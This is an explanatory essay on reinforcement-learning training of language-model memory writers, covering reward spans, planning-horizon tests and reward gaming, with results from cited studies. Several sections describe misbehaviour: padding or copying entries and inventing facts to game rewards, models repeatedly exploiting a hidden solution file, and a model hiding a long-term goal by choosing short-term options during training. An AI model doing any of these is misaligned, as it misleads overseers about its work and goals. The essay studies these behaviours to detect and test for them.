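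A write can still influence the writer's later edits, because the writer sees existing entries. An entry such as "never delete anything about pets" could prevent a deletion in session 12 and earn reward for it in session 32. Recorded dialogues therefore don't rule out every reward for steering, though whether this kind is desirable depends on the instruction.

If a developer replaces the recordings with a simulated user who reacts to answers, the same reward code can begin to reward changes in the user's behaviour, even if the number of sessions and the discount stay the same. Anyone who works out a reward span should therefore also note what a write can change before the result arrives, as in the last column of this table.

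| System | Latest result that counts toward the reward | Weight of that result | What can change before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1, single write | Question right after the write | Full | Nothing |
| Mem-α | Questions after the last chunk | Full | The writer's later edits |
| Memory-R2, complete rollouts | The session's own questions, up to 31 sessions later | Full | The writer's later edits |
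| Memory-R2, reruns | The session's own questions, right after the session | Full | Edits in the same session |
| MemRL | The task that used the entry | Full, with γ = 0 for later tasks | The attempt at that task |
| MemQ | Later tasks linked through new entries | Falls with each link | Later attempts and new entries |
| MemCon | End of the current task | Falls with each decision before the end | The rest of that task |
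| MemoPilot | Next game | Full | Play in the next game |

MemRL, MemQ and MemCon do not change the model that writes memory entries, so for them the table shows how far credit extends but not how far training shapes what the model writes.

Liao and colleagues varied MemQ's discount factor, γ, and found no single best setting. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, success was about 63 percent with γ = 0.5 and about 56 percent with γ = 0.9. On BFCL, which tests calls to software tools, success was about 76 percent when γ was between 0.8 and 1, compared with 73 percent at γ = 0. On DSBench, a set of data-science tasks, 0.5 and 0.9 did equally well. These results suggest that carrying credit further can hurt on some tasks, but MemQ measures distance in links between entries, so we can't infer from them how many sessions a reward should cover.

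### Three games in a run, one game of credit

In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a memory model whose notes affect what happens next. Their system, MemoPilot, helps a frozen language model play several games in a row against the same opponent, another language model that follows a written strategy.

They used two games, rock-paper-scissors and limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a game has six rounds, and the score is rounds won minus rounds lost. In the poker, a game consists of two hands played with the same cards, and the players swap positions for the second hand. The score is the chips won or lost over both hands.

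The player starts the first game without any notes. The memory model then reads a record of the game and writes an analysis, a list of hypotheses about the opponent with the evidence for each, and instructions for the next game. Only the instructions go to the player, but the memory model gets the whole text back when it writes its next update. In one poker example, the instructions include "Do not fold to opponent's raises."

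Each training run has three games and therefore two memory updates. Cai and colleagues state the objective as the total score in games 2 and 3, but they compute the advantages differently. They sample 16 runs against the same opponent and set

A₁ = r₂ − (group mean of r₂) and A₂ = r₃ − (group mean of r₃),

where r₂ and r₃ are the scores in games 2 and 3. The first update gets credit only for game 2, and the second only for game 3.

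Suppose the first update's instructions make the player lose one chip in game 2, relative to the group, but lead the opponent to reveal a weakness worth five chips in game 3. The first update has an advantage of −1, so training makes it less likely. If the reward were the total of both games, its advantage would be +4. MemoPilot's reward span is therefore one game, even though its stated objective covers two.

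### What next-game credit achieved

Cai and colleagues tested MemoPilot against opponents whose strategies were not in its training. The table gives average scores over five games. The player was Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, and the memory model was trained from the same model.

| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.43 | −1.36 |
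| Notes from the untrained memory model | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Notes from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model | 1.64 | −0.78 |
| The opponent's actual strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| Counter-strategy by experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from MemoPilot | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The improvement over the untrained model is large in both games. It also carried over to a stronger player, Qwen3-235B, without further training, with scores of 3.27 and 1.31. The poker result is based on only nine unfamiliar strategies, so how well MemoPilot would handle other opponents is less certain.

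The opponent's actual strategy helped so little because the player still had to turn that description into good moves, which it often failed to do. MemoPilot's notes instead contain instructions that training has fitted to how such a player behaves. MemoPilot can also revise its notes after each game, whereas the human players wrote their counter-strategies only once.

The gains were smaller outside these games. On StreamBench, which gives an agent a series of related tasks, MemoPilot raised accuracy from 69.5 to 73.5 percent on database queries and from 50.0 to 56.3 percent on data-science programming, compared with no memory.

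### Why the cumulative reward did worse

Cai and colleagues also trained a version that credited each update with the sum of the rewards from all later games in the run. Its poker score was 0.61, compared with 2.03 for next-game credit. This still beat the untrained model's notes, but they report that training with the cumulative reward often collapsed after some number of steps.

They attribute this to variance. Later games bring new cards and chance events, which make it harder to tell whether an update was good. They think this pushes the memory model toward generic advice instead of advice about the particular opponent.

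Variance probably contributed to the drop but may not explain all of it. In a three-game run, summing later games adds game 3 to the first update's reward but leaves the second update's reward unchanged, since only one game follows it. If games 2 and 3 are independent and equally variable, this doubles the variance of the first update's reward. By the earlier sample-size formula, that update would need twice as many samples, which suggests slower learning more than a collapse.

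All poker runs in a training group receive the same cards in the same game, so much of the luck of the deal should cancel when the program subtracts the group mean. Other sources of variance remain, including the players' random choices and the second update, which may discard the first update's advice before game 3. Repeating the experiment with larger groups would test whether variance is the cause. If it is, more samples should restore the cumulative version's performance.

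Extending credit by just one game made this training much worse, so a longer reward span can lead to worse results even when the developer cares about the total over all games.

### Longer runs without a longer span

Cai and colleagues also trained one memory model on runs of two games and another on runs of five, then tested both over ten games in a row. The model trained on five-game runs did better, and its lead grew as the games went on.

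Each update still got credit only for the next game, so a longer reward span can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that longer runs give the memory model practice at revising notes. A two-game run has a single update, which the model always writes from an empty memory. A five-game run has four updates, three of which revise earlier notes, so the model learns to correct hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. A developer who wants good notes over many sessions may therefore be able to train on long runs while crediting each write only for the next session.

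The notes also stayed useful well beyond one game. After five games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent, the player averaged 5.22 out of a possible 6 in the next five, close to winning every round. It averaged 3.28 over the first five, but that includes a game without notes. If it scored 0.43 in that game, the average for players without memory, then it averaged about 4.0 in the other four. That is still below 5.22, so the later notes seem to have been better.

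This makes sense for an opponent that keeps the same strategy. An accurate description of how it plays helps in the next game and in the tenth, so credit for the next game is enough to train the model to write it. The advantage shrank when opponents changed, with the poker score falling from 2.03 to 1.21 against opponents that switched strategy every two games, and to 1.25 against an opponent with a memory of its own.

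Next-game credit also discourages notes that give up something now to learn more for later. This may matter little in Cai and colleagues' poker games, because the record shows both players' cards after each hand, so the memory model learns a lot about the opponent without special effort. An assistant's memory writer often has less information. A note telling the reader to ask Andrew which forms he has already filed might take time from his tasks in the next session but save time in every session after that. Training that credits only the next session would make the writer less likely to save that note.

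## Testing whether the writer plans over the span it is rewarded for

Crediting only the next session makes a writer less likely to save the note about Andrew's forms, but this doesn't tell us how far ahead the writer looks when it decides. The worry that a long reward span produces a long planning horizon rests on three premises:

1. Training favours writes that pay off within the reward span.
2. To choose such writes well in varied cases, the writer must be sensitive to later consequences.
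3. Sensitivity to later consequences amounts to planning.

Good experimental evidence supports the first. The second fails whenever a simple habit earns the reward, and the third depends on what we mean by planning.

### Longer credit can change what a model chooses

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, trained models on a task in which looking ahead sometimes changes the best action. The model has to find a hidden answer, and it can call tools that return unreliable evidence before answering. A correct answer earns 1, reduced according to the cost of the calls.

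Suppose the model is 70 percent sure of one of two answers, and each of two tools independently points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. One call can't improve the model's guess, because a result favoring the other answer only makes the two equally likely. A rule that looks one call ahead therefore answers immediately. But two results favoring the other answer would change the guess, so making both calls raises the chance of being right to 78.4 percent. If the penalty for each call is small, a planner makes the first call because a second could then change its answer.

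Wu and colleagues trained transformers from rewards alone, then tested them on 1,024 situations in which a full planner and the one-step rule choose different actions. Models rewarded for the final result chose the planner's action in 88.7 percent of these situations and the one-step rule's in 8.1 percent. Models rewarded only for the immediate progress from each call chose the planner's action in 11.4 percent and the one-step rule's in 86.5 percent.

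They also varied the discount factor, which sets how much credit a call gets for later progress. The models switched from mostly matching the one-step rule to mostly matching the planner at a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.7. Raising it above about 0.95 made almost no difference. Scoring every call doesn't prevent look-ahead. When the scores for each call added up in a way that left the best actions unchanged, the models chose the planner's action in 87.9 percent of cases.

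The contrast between final and one-step rewards also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model that read the tasks as text, and it persisted when the text was reworded. This strongly supports the claim that the reward span can shape choices. But the model is told how reliable each tool is and a task lasts only a few calls, whereas a memory writer has to guess what Andrew will ask about over thirty sessions.

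### A habit can earn the same reward

A memory writer that always records names and dates can earn delayed reward without planning ahead, as can one that always keeps both of two compatible facts. This is a serious objection to the second premise, and it holds as long as the same kinds of entry are best whatever later sessions involve.

Wu and colleagues ruled out fixed scripts by randomising the tools' reliability, their costs, the budget and the number of calls allowed. Similarly, a memory writer would need to look ahead if the best entry depended on information it had about the future. For example, half of the training dialogues might say that Andrew's project ends this week and the other half that it runs for months. If the dialogues never give such information, or if the same entry is best in either case, training need not produce anything beyond a good habit.

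Training over longer horizons can itself give an agent a habit of working longer than necessary. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained at different horizons. On one task, the shorter-horizon agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, while an agent trained at twice that horizon succeeded in three of eight and took runs about 1.8 times as long. On another task, the longer-horizon agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and then broke the script while trying to fix it.

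The same persistence helped on tasks that required recovery from mistakes. An agent that planned well would persist on those tasks and stop on the others. This agent seems to have learned to keep going regardless of the task, which is a long horizon in one sense but not a sign of planning. Similarly, a memory writer trained on long dialogues could learn to keep more entries, even for a user who will never return.

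### Why success on longer inputs doesn't show planning

Mem-α succeeds on streams far longer than those it was trained on, but its writer could do this by handling each chunk well, without planning further ahead.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines horizon generalization as becoming better at reaching distant goals after training only on nearby ones, and proves that some policies have this property. The proof relies on policies that are invariant to planning, which roughly means that they take the same action whether they are given the distant goal or a waypoint on the way to it. Such a policy can reach a distant goal without having planned the route.

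Wu and colleagues' results contain a similar warning. They trained one transformer to imitate a rule for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The rule keeps a count and an average for each option and favours those it has tried less. The rule never works through a sequence of future choices, yet the transformer followed it almost as closely over 32 choices as over the 16 it had trained on. On tool tasks with six calls, longer than it had seen in training, the model trained with one-step rewards fell short of the best possible return by only 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.019 for the model trained on final results.

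A long input tests how well a model uses the past, but it doesn't test planning when little of the task remains. After five of six calls, the model has a long record to read but only one call left, so the full planner and the one-step rule agree. Wu and colleagues therefore don't count success at that point as evidence of planning. Similarly, a question after the last of 32 sessions can test whether earlier notes survived, but a correct answer doesn't show why the writer kept them.

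### When sensitivity counts as planning

A better test keeps the past and present fixed and changes only the future. Wu and colleagues raised the number of remaining calls from two to four while leaving the evidence and the currently available actions unchanged. They then measured how much probability moved from some actions to others, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The shift was 0.204 for an ideal planner, 0.187 for the model trained on final results, and 0.021 for the model trained on one-step rewards.

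Information about the hidden answer was nearly as accurate in one model's internal states as in the other's, so the gap doesn't seem to come from one model having interpreted the evidence better. Training on final results apparently changed how the model used that information.

A model could still pass such a test by learning separate rules for two remaining calls and for four. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith makes a related distinction between reasoning explicitly about how to reach a goal and relying on local heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts can fail in a different market. Carlsmith expects limited computation and a narrow range of environments to favour heuristics, and varied environments to favour explicit reasoning.

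Sensitivity is enough to predict which entries a writer will save in familiar situations, whatever process produces it. The process matters more in new situations. A writer that works out consequences could discover a way of steering users that training never rewarded, while one that follows learned rules would probably need to have come across something similar.

### Knowing about a delay and acting on it

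Pretraining also complicates the argument, because it exposes a language model to text about debts, diets and careers before anyone trains it to take notes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models discount the future several times less steeply than humans do, though this preference changes with context. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates short-term from long-term choices. Adding to or subtracting from the activity along this direction made the model more or less likely to choose to wait for a larger sum of money.

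A model might already favour distant benefits before its memory writes are first rewarded, though it won't necessarily act on what it knows about long-run effects. A long planning horizon after training is then weaker evidence of the reward span's influence, so a developer has to test the model before this training as well as after.

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, tested this in a simulated food wholesaler. A model buys stock every morning for 90 days. Each morning is a new conversation, but the model's own notebook and the business records carry over. The setup therefore resembles one in which a model writes memories for later sessions. In some versions, customers who receive incomplete orders buy less for weeks. The model can prevent this by turning on a protection that buys the missing goods locally,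 at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

Nine leading models played 323 such quarters. In 21.4 percent of them, the model wrote down that its own shortfalls had caused the falling orders. In only 3.7 percent, it both wrote this down and protected all customers within three mornings.

Each business also had a version that looked identical on the first day but had no delayed penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 raised its protection by 13.2 percentage points after day 14 when customers reacted to shortfalls and by 25.6 points when they didn't. Without this control, the first rise could have been mistaken for learning from consequences. None of the nine models showed a reliably larger rise with the penalty than without it. Two were already protecting nearly everything by day 14, so the comparison couldn't detect anything they had learned earlier.

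Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B on the last 5 to 30 days of recorded quarters. They restored the business to its state on a given morning and ran four continuations. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the recorded run and 0 otherwise. They tested the trained model over full 90-day quarters in a business it hadn't seen. They gave it and the untrained model the same instructions, which included protecting all customers from the first day.

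| Result per 90-day quarter | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times the model switched protection off | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognition of the effects of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Quarters losing over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The more consistent behaviour carried over from stretches of at most 30 days to 90-day quarters. The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it may be due to chance. Training used only 64 continuations, in groups of four. In half of the groups, all four continuations earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

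The model probably didn't learn to plan. It followed a rule in its instructions, but it held too little stock to do so cheaply and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases. About 90 percent of that spending happened while it had cheaper wholesale offers it could afford. A planner would have ordered earlier. A stronger habit of keeping commitments explains the results better than a longer planning horizon does, though the experiment didn't test what the model wrote in its notebook.

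### Goals that reach past the reward span

A short reward span doesn't guarantee a short planning horizon either. Carlsmith calls a goal a *beyond-episode goal* if it concerns consequences after the end of the incentivized episode, the period whose consequences training directly rewards. In his example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. If training never makes the model choose between coins now and coins later, both goals can earn the same reward.

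For a memory writer with a reward span of one session, the corresponding goals might be "keep notes that help next time" and "keep complete records on this user". Both lead to much the same entries as long as the store has plenty of room. The second goal seems at least as natural because it has no time limit. Carlsmith gives this as a reason to expect beyond-episode goals, since making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point may take extra work.

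Training discourages a goal that extends beyond the rewarded span when pursuing that goal lowers reward within the span. For example, if space is short and the writer keeps an entry needed next year instead of one needed tomorrow, it loses reward. Carlsmith suggests creating such choices on purpose and training against the long-term option. He expects this to work best before the model understands how it is being trained. A model that does understand might choose the short-term option to keep its long-term goal from being changed.

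He also considers whether training could produce a long-term goal because a model with such a goal would have a motive to score well. Training changes a model in small steps, and a slightly longer horizon may bring no extra reward, so he doubts this route without ruling it out. His discussion is theoretical and doesn't show how often any of this happens. But he cites an experiment by Krueger and colleagues as evidence that even a learner that ignores later reward can sometimes learn to make sacrifices for it.

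### When the only future is a set of questions

One argument against alarm is that the writer can't influence what it will be asked when the dialogues are recorded and the questions are fixed, like those of Yan and colleagues. Planning can then at most improve the answers, which is what the developer wants.

I see no good reason to reject most of this argument for present systems trained on recorded dialogues. The remaining risk comes mainly from generalisation. In such training, the goals "make later answers correct" and "make later sessions score well" lead to the same writes. They can lead to different writes once the writer works with live users, because its notes can influence what those users request. A writer that learned the broader goal of scoring well could then save an entry that leads Andrew to ask for easier things, though it would have to find this strategy itself because training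 would never have rewarded it. The argument doesn't cover training with simulated users who react to answers.

### Three tests for a memory writer

There seems to be no published test of a memory writer's planning horizon. The tests below adapt the approach of changing the future while keeping the present fixed, using a reward span of three sessions as an example.

The memory store has room for one more entry, and Andrew has mentioned two jobs he will need help with. Entry A would let the reader answer one question two sessions from now, and entry B would let it answer three. Both entries are accurate and equally long. We change only when B will be needed according to the dialogue, so that its three questions fall inside the rewarded span in one version and outside it in the other.

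| When B is needed | Habit | Planning within the span | Planning beyond the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| In two sessions | Same choice throughout | B | B |
| In six sessions | Same choice throughout | A | B |
| In six sessions, but Andrew will stop after four | Same choice throughout | A | A |

The last row is needed because a writer that always saves the entry with more questions would also choose B in the first two rows. Repeating the test with the jobs swapped would reveal any preference for one topic.

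We can also estimate how steeply the writer discounts later sessions by varying B's reward. Suppose B's reward comes four sessions after A's, and the writer switches to B once B's reward is 1.5 times as large. Its discount factor is then about 0.90 per session, since 0.90⁴ is roughly 1 ÷ 1.5. A writer that plans only within three sessions wouldn't switch, however large B's reward was.

*A loss now and a gain later.* Suppose a note for the reader to ask about Andrew's forms lowers reward by 0.05 in the next session and raises it by 0.15 in the third session, in the sixth, or never, depending on his plans as described in the dialogue. A writer acting from habit makes the same choice in all three versions. A writer that plans only within the span it is rewarded for saves the note only if the gain comes in the third session, while one that plans beyond that span also saves it for a gain in the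 sixth. The reward sizes have to allow for the training discount. With γ = 0.5, a gain of 0.15 in the third session is discounted to 0.0375, which is less than the 0.05 loss, so even a perfect planner would not save the note.

Some existing training methods could produce models for this test. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) credits early attempts at a task for success in later attempts, using a separate discount factor between attempts. *MAGE* (2026) carries written reflections from one episode to the next and uses the reward from the final episode. A developer could train several copies with different amounts of credit for later results and check whether this changes their willingness to give up early reward. It might not, since *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trains models for their total reward over many turns of choosing between uncertain options and still reports a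 bias toward exploiting what already looks good.

We tell the writer that this is its last session with Andrew, in a setup where each saved entry slightly reduces its reward. A writer that plans ahead should save less than before, while one acting from habit should save as much. To test how far ahead it plans, we instead tell it that either four or ten more sessions will follow. A writer that plans only over the three sessions it is rewarded for should make the same choices in both cases. One that plans further should, when told ten, save more entries that would be useful in the fifth of those sessions or later.

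The words "last session" could also act as an instruction not to take notes, so it is better to state the number of remaining sessions in a neutral field and try every value from zero to ten. If the writer's choices change only at zero, it has probably learned a rule about endings. If they change steadily up to three and then stay the same, that is much better evidence of planning within the span.

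We should run all three tests on the model before training, on the trained writer, and on another copy trained on the same data with a reward span of zero. Only a difference between the two trained copies can be attributed to the reward span. We should also ask the writer when each entry will be needed, since a writer that misread the schedule would look like one acting from habit. If choices vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula we need about 50 runs of each version for a difference of 0.2 to equal two standard errors.

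A result that shows planning beyond the span is more informative than a result that doesn't, because a writer that recognises the test and wants to protect a long-term goal could choose the short-term entry every time. Its choices would then match those of a writer that plans only within the span.

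## Checking whether the writer is gaming the reward

A writer can plan well over many sessions and still keep poor notes if its reward doesn't depend on how good the notes are. It *games* the reward when it scores higher without keeping better notes. It can do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

How a writer could game the reward depends on what the reward counts. A developer can reward a write when the search program retrieves the entry, when the retrieved text contains the evidence for the answer, or when the reader answers correctly. Retrieval is the easiest of these to log and to game.

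### A padded entry that displaces a useful one

Suppose the store holds entry A, "Andrew adopted a dog named Buddy", and entry B, "Andrew adopted a dog named Scout". In a later session, Andrew says he buys pet food on Fridays, and the writer adds a third entry. The next question is "Which dogs has Andrew adopted as pets?"

A simple search program checks each entry for the words "dogs", "Andrew", "adopted" and "pets", ignoring plural endings. It returns the two entries that contain the most of these words and picks the older one in a tie. A and B each contain three. The third entry could take one of these forms:

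- Plain: "Andrew buys pet food on Fridays." This contains two of the words.
- Padded: "Andrew, adopted, dogs, pets: Andrew buys pet food on Fridays." This contains all four.
- Copied: "Andrew adopted a dog named Buddy. Andrew adopted a dog named Scout. Andrew buys pet food on Fridays." This also contains all four.

| Third entry | Search returns | Third entry retrieved | Share of evidence retrieved | Answer correct |
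|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | Padded entry and A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copied | Copied entry and A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward counts retrieval, the padded entry earns 1 and the plain one earns 0, so GRPO would favour the padded entry. But the padding pushes out the entry about Scout, so the reader names only Buddy and gets the question wrong.

The total number of retrievals across the whole store gives the writer nothing to learn from, because the search program returns two entries whatever the store contains, so the total is always 2. Rewarding individual entries does give a signal, but an entry then gets more reward when it displaces another from the results. Two copies of the padded entry would take both places, and the reader would see neither dog's name.

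Some padding is useful, such as adding "Andrew" and "dog" to "Scout joined the household in autumn". Padding is harmful when it causes an entry to be retrieved for questions it can't answer.

Training may produce harmful padding, but this is conjecture. BM25, the search method in Mem-α, gives rare words more weight and lowers the scores of long entries, so padding would raise an entry's score only if its words were well chosen. The sample entries Wang and colleagues print from their trained writer are ordinary sentences.

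### Copying instead of selecting

The copied entry gets the maximum score on all three targets, although the writer selected nothing. Unless the reward includes a penalty for size, copying doesn't lower the writer's reward until the store grows so large that the search program starts to miss entries.

Mem-α's writer came close to this on some kinds of text, as the store sizes reported by Wang and colleagues show:

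| Type of text | Input tokens | Store before training | Store after training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passages (SQuAD) | 10,600 | 3,300 | 10,100 | 0.338 | 0.786 |
| Labelled questions (TREC-C) | 3,900 | 2,300 | 4,000 | 0.416 | 0.666 |
| Labelled commands (NLU) | 6,100 | 2,900 | 6,500 | 0.381 | 0.658 |
| Book chapters (BookSum) | 15,400 | 900 | 2,200 | 0.130 | 0.187 |

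For the labelled questions and commands, the trained writer's store was slightly longer than the input. Wang and colleagues don't describe this as gaming, and storing that much may be sensible given the questions they used. A question about an encyclopedia passage can concern almost any sentence, and classification needs the labelled examples. For book chapters, the store was only about a seventh of the original length, so the writer doesn't copy everything. But the rise on encyclopedia passages is weak evidence of better selection, since searching the original text scored 0.762, close to the writer's 0.786.

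Rewarding the presence of evidence makes copying even safer for the writer, because the reward no longer depends on whether the reader can find the answer in a long entry. The reward also depends on how a program checks for the evidence. In Memory-R2, each entry carries the identifiers of the dialogue turns it came from, and Yan and colleagues count a needed turn as missing if its identifier is not in the store. An update that shortened the entries about Buddy and Scout to "Andrew has dogs" could keep both identifiers but lose both names.

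Yan and colleagues use this count as a diagnostic and leave it out of the reward. This is safer because a writer rewarded for the count could attach identifiers to nearly empty entries.

### Correct answers from poor notes

Rewarding correct answers removes the incentive for useless padding, but the writer can still get those answers in any way that works. Suppose no one in the dialogue says where Andrew walks his dogs, but questions of this sort are common. If the writer invents an entry that he walks them in the park, it might be right 30 percent of the time. An exact-match reward gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so the invented entry adds 0.3 to the expected reward. Including questions that can't be answered from the dialogue would penalise such guesses if the reward favoured admitting ignorance, but Memory-R1's training left out these adversarial questions.

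A memory entry with an instruction to list every likely answer would gain more from a lenient model judge than from F1. If the reference answer is "Scout" and the reader answers "Buddy, Scout, Max", the F1 is 0.5, but a judge that checks only whether the correct name appears would give full marks. Training might teach a writer either trick, but this is again conjecture.

There is better evidence that correct answers can hide damage to the store. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for adding a model that checks every update in *TRUSTMEM*. A wrong answer might come from an early omission, a later overwrite or a mistake by the reader. A bad update can also go undetected behind a right answer until another question depends on it. In one of their examples, MemAgent received labelled sample commands, such as one to add an email address to the user's contacts, and recorded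 them as things the user had done on a particular date. These errors show what an answer score can miss, but they don't show that training on answers caused them.

Memory-R2's results contain a clear case of the two measures disagreeing. Yan and colleagues tested several changes to their system and reported both F1 and missing evidence:

| Version | F1 | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.67 | 6.72% |
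| Only the editing role trained | 45.34 | 16.10% |
| Separate weights for extracting and editing | 44.31 | 33.00% |
| One role for extracting and editing | 39.14 | 18.00% |

The version with separate weights had lost a third of the evidence, yet its F1 was about five points higher than the single-role version's. It was only one point lower than the F1 of the version that trained just the editing role, which had lost half as much evidence. A reader would not have guessed from the F1 scores alone how much was missing.

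### Material that no training question asks about

A writer also learns from the choice of training questions what it can safely drop. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice by training the same model on different sets of questions. The model was the reader, and a simple program filled the store, so the results apply to writers only by analogy.

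Training on 152 LoCoMo questions raised the reader's F1 on LongMemEval from 0.141 to 0.147. But the score fell on three of the six question types, including questions about time, where it went from 0.194 to 0.182. Training on 60 LongMemEval questions raised the score on those questions to 0.202. Training on a mix of both sets gave the best overall score, 0.155.

All these differences are small, and He and colleagues don't claim that the changes for single question types are statistically robust. Their LoCoMo breakdown is even less usable because it doesn't add up to their overall scores. The LongMemEval figures do illustrate how a slightly better average can hide losses on some question types.

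In a preparatory step of the same work, He and colleagues removed assistant replies of more than 40 words from the store, which halved the number of entries. Average F1 during training then rose from 0.159 to 0.194, so a store without most of the assistant's advice scores better on these questions. Training a writer on them would likewise reward it for dropping that advice, and a user who later asked what the assistant had recommended might get no answer.

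### Logging each part of the reward

A rising total reward doesn't show which part of it is rising. Liu and colleagues therefore logged five measures separately when they trained BetaMem's writer: the share of target items covered, complete omissions, duplicates, redundant updates and the number of writes.

Over 50 training steps, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.86 and the penalty for omissions fell from 0.18 to 0.008, so the writer was recording much more of what it was rewarded for recording. Liu and colleagues also logged redundant updates to object locations, and marked step 14 as a point where coverage was already relatively high and these updates were relatively infrequent. A developer who kept the version with the highest total reward might have chosen one that made more redundant updates.

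Coverage passed 0.48, the level of the teacher's data, within four steps. This doesn't show that the writer had become better than its teacher at choosing what to keep, because the target items came from the partly trained writer's own runs.

Liu and colleagues measured the 92.08 percent accuracy on LoCoMo with the original Qwen3.5-9B as the writer, before any of this training, so it isn't evidence that the training improved later answers.

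Some of their precautions are worth copying. They score writes before a program repairs them, so the writer can't earn reward for mistakes that the program would fix. A write that only copies an object's name earns no credit for recording what happened to that object. They also tested the reward on artificial examples with known targets, including omissions, invented objects and copied names, to see whether it scored them as intended. Such tests can find flaws in the reward before a writer exploits them, but only the kinds of flaws that someone thought to test for.

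### Remembering how to exploit a flaw

A memory store might also carry an exploit from one session to the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied repeated exploitation by planting flaws in text games and using a program to detect when a model used them. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, and reading a hidden file that contained the solution counted as a hack.

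Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times each. The models often played several games before they first opened the file. Once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again, at a much higher rate than the average over all games. Two other models never hacked in this setup.

This is evidence that a flaw can keep affecting behaviour after a model has found it, but the experiment didn't train a memory writer. The models kept the complete record of earlier games in their input, so they didn't have to decide what to save.

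Memory may not explain the whole difference between the average hacking rate and the rate after a first hack. If half of the runs hacked in every game and the other half never did, the average rate would be 50 percent and the rate after a first hack would be 100 percent, even if the models remembered nothing. Clearing the input between games in some runs would show how much memory contributes.

A memory writer could game the reward by saving an entry such as "the solution is in the hidden file". The reader could then use the file in later sessions without having to find it again, and an outcome reward would credit the entry with every later win. Developers can test for this by planting a similar file in one session and checking whether the writer records its location. They should also check whether the reader uses the entry, since the writer might have recorded the file in order to report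 it.

Telling the model not to exploit flaws only partly solves the problem. In separate single-game experiments, Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate of hacking for all five models but didn't bring it to zero.

### Asking new kinds of questions

To find out what information the writer has learned to drop, a developer can leave one type of question out of training, such as questions about dates, and test the writer on it afterwards. New questions of the types used in training can't show this. The developer should ideally compare a writer trained without date questions, a writer trained with them, and the untrained model. If the writer trained without date questions does worse on them than the untrained model but better on other types, training has probably taught it to neglect dates.

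The test needs enough questions of the type left out. LongMemEval's smallest type has only 20 questions in the test set used by He and colleagues. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the earlier formula puts two standard errors of the difference between two writers at about 0.25. Testing both stores on the same questions reduces the noise, because hard questions then lower both writers' scores.

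A loss on the new type doesn't prove gaming. If space is short and users mostly ask about other things, dropping dates may be right. A writer that passes may still neglect something the developer didn't think to ask about.

### Changing the search program and the reader

Another check is to replace the search program and keep the store as it is. In the example with the padded entry, a search program that compares meaning would be less likely to favor a list of keywords. If the store is small enough, the developer can also give the reader all of it, which removes any advantage an entry gets from appearing in the search results.

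A weaker reader lowers every score, so it is more useful to compare how much the trained writer improves on the untrained one with each reader. Yan and colleagues found that training Memory-R2's writer raised F1 from 30.6 to 49.7 with the large reader used in training, and from 26.4 to 45.2 with an untrained 7-billion-parameter reader. The gains of 19.1 and 18.8 points are nearly equal, which is good evidence that the writer hadn't merely adapted to the larger reader.

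Their writer also did better than the untrained model on all three test benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. Mem-α's main comparisons are less informative in this respect because Wang and colleagues used BM25 and Qwen3-32B for both training and testing.

A writer can fail this check without gaming the reward, for example because it writes for a keyword search that the product will keep using. It can also game the reward and still pass, since the two readers may share a weakness, such as relying on any confidently worded entry.

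### Limiting the size of the store

Limiting the size of the memory store discourages copying. Yang and colleagues included a small term for compactness in TRUSTMEM's reward to prevent excessive copying. Without it, the average score on their validation data fell from 66.3 to 61.8, so a more compact store seems to have helped the reader here too.

But the writer can also game a size term by dropping information. In Mem-α, raising the compression weight from 0.05 to 0.2 shrank the store for labelled questions from 4,000 to 400 tokens, for an input of 3,900 tokens. The compression score therefore rose by about 0.92, which adds 0.18 to the reward at the higher weight. Accuracy fell by only 0.11, so by these averages the writer gained more reward by discarding most of the examples than it lost in correct answers. At the original weight, the smaller store would have added only 0.05, and keeping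 the examples would have earned more reward.

The same change shrank the store for encyclopedia passages only from 10,100 to 9,800 tokens, so a developer who tracked only the average size would see moderate compression.

Memory-R2's size penalty gives less incentive to discard entries, because deleting more of them doesn't reduce the penalty once the store is within its limit. Yan and colleagues tried four weights for this penalty, from 0 (no penalty) to 0.5, and got the best answers at 0.3.

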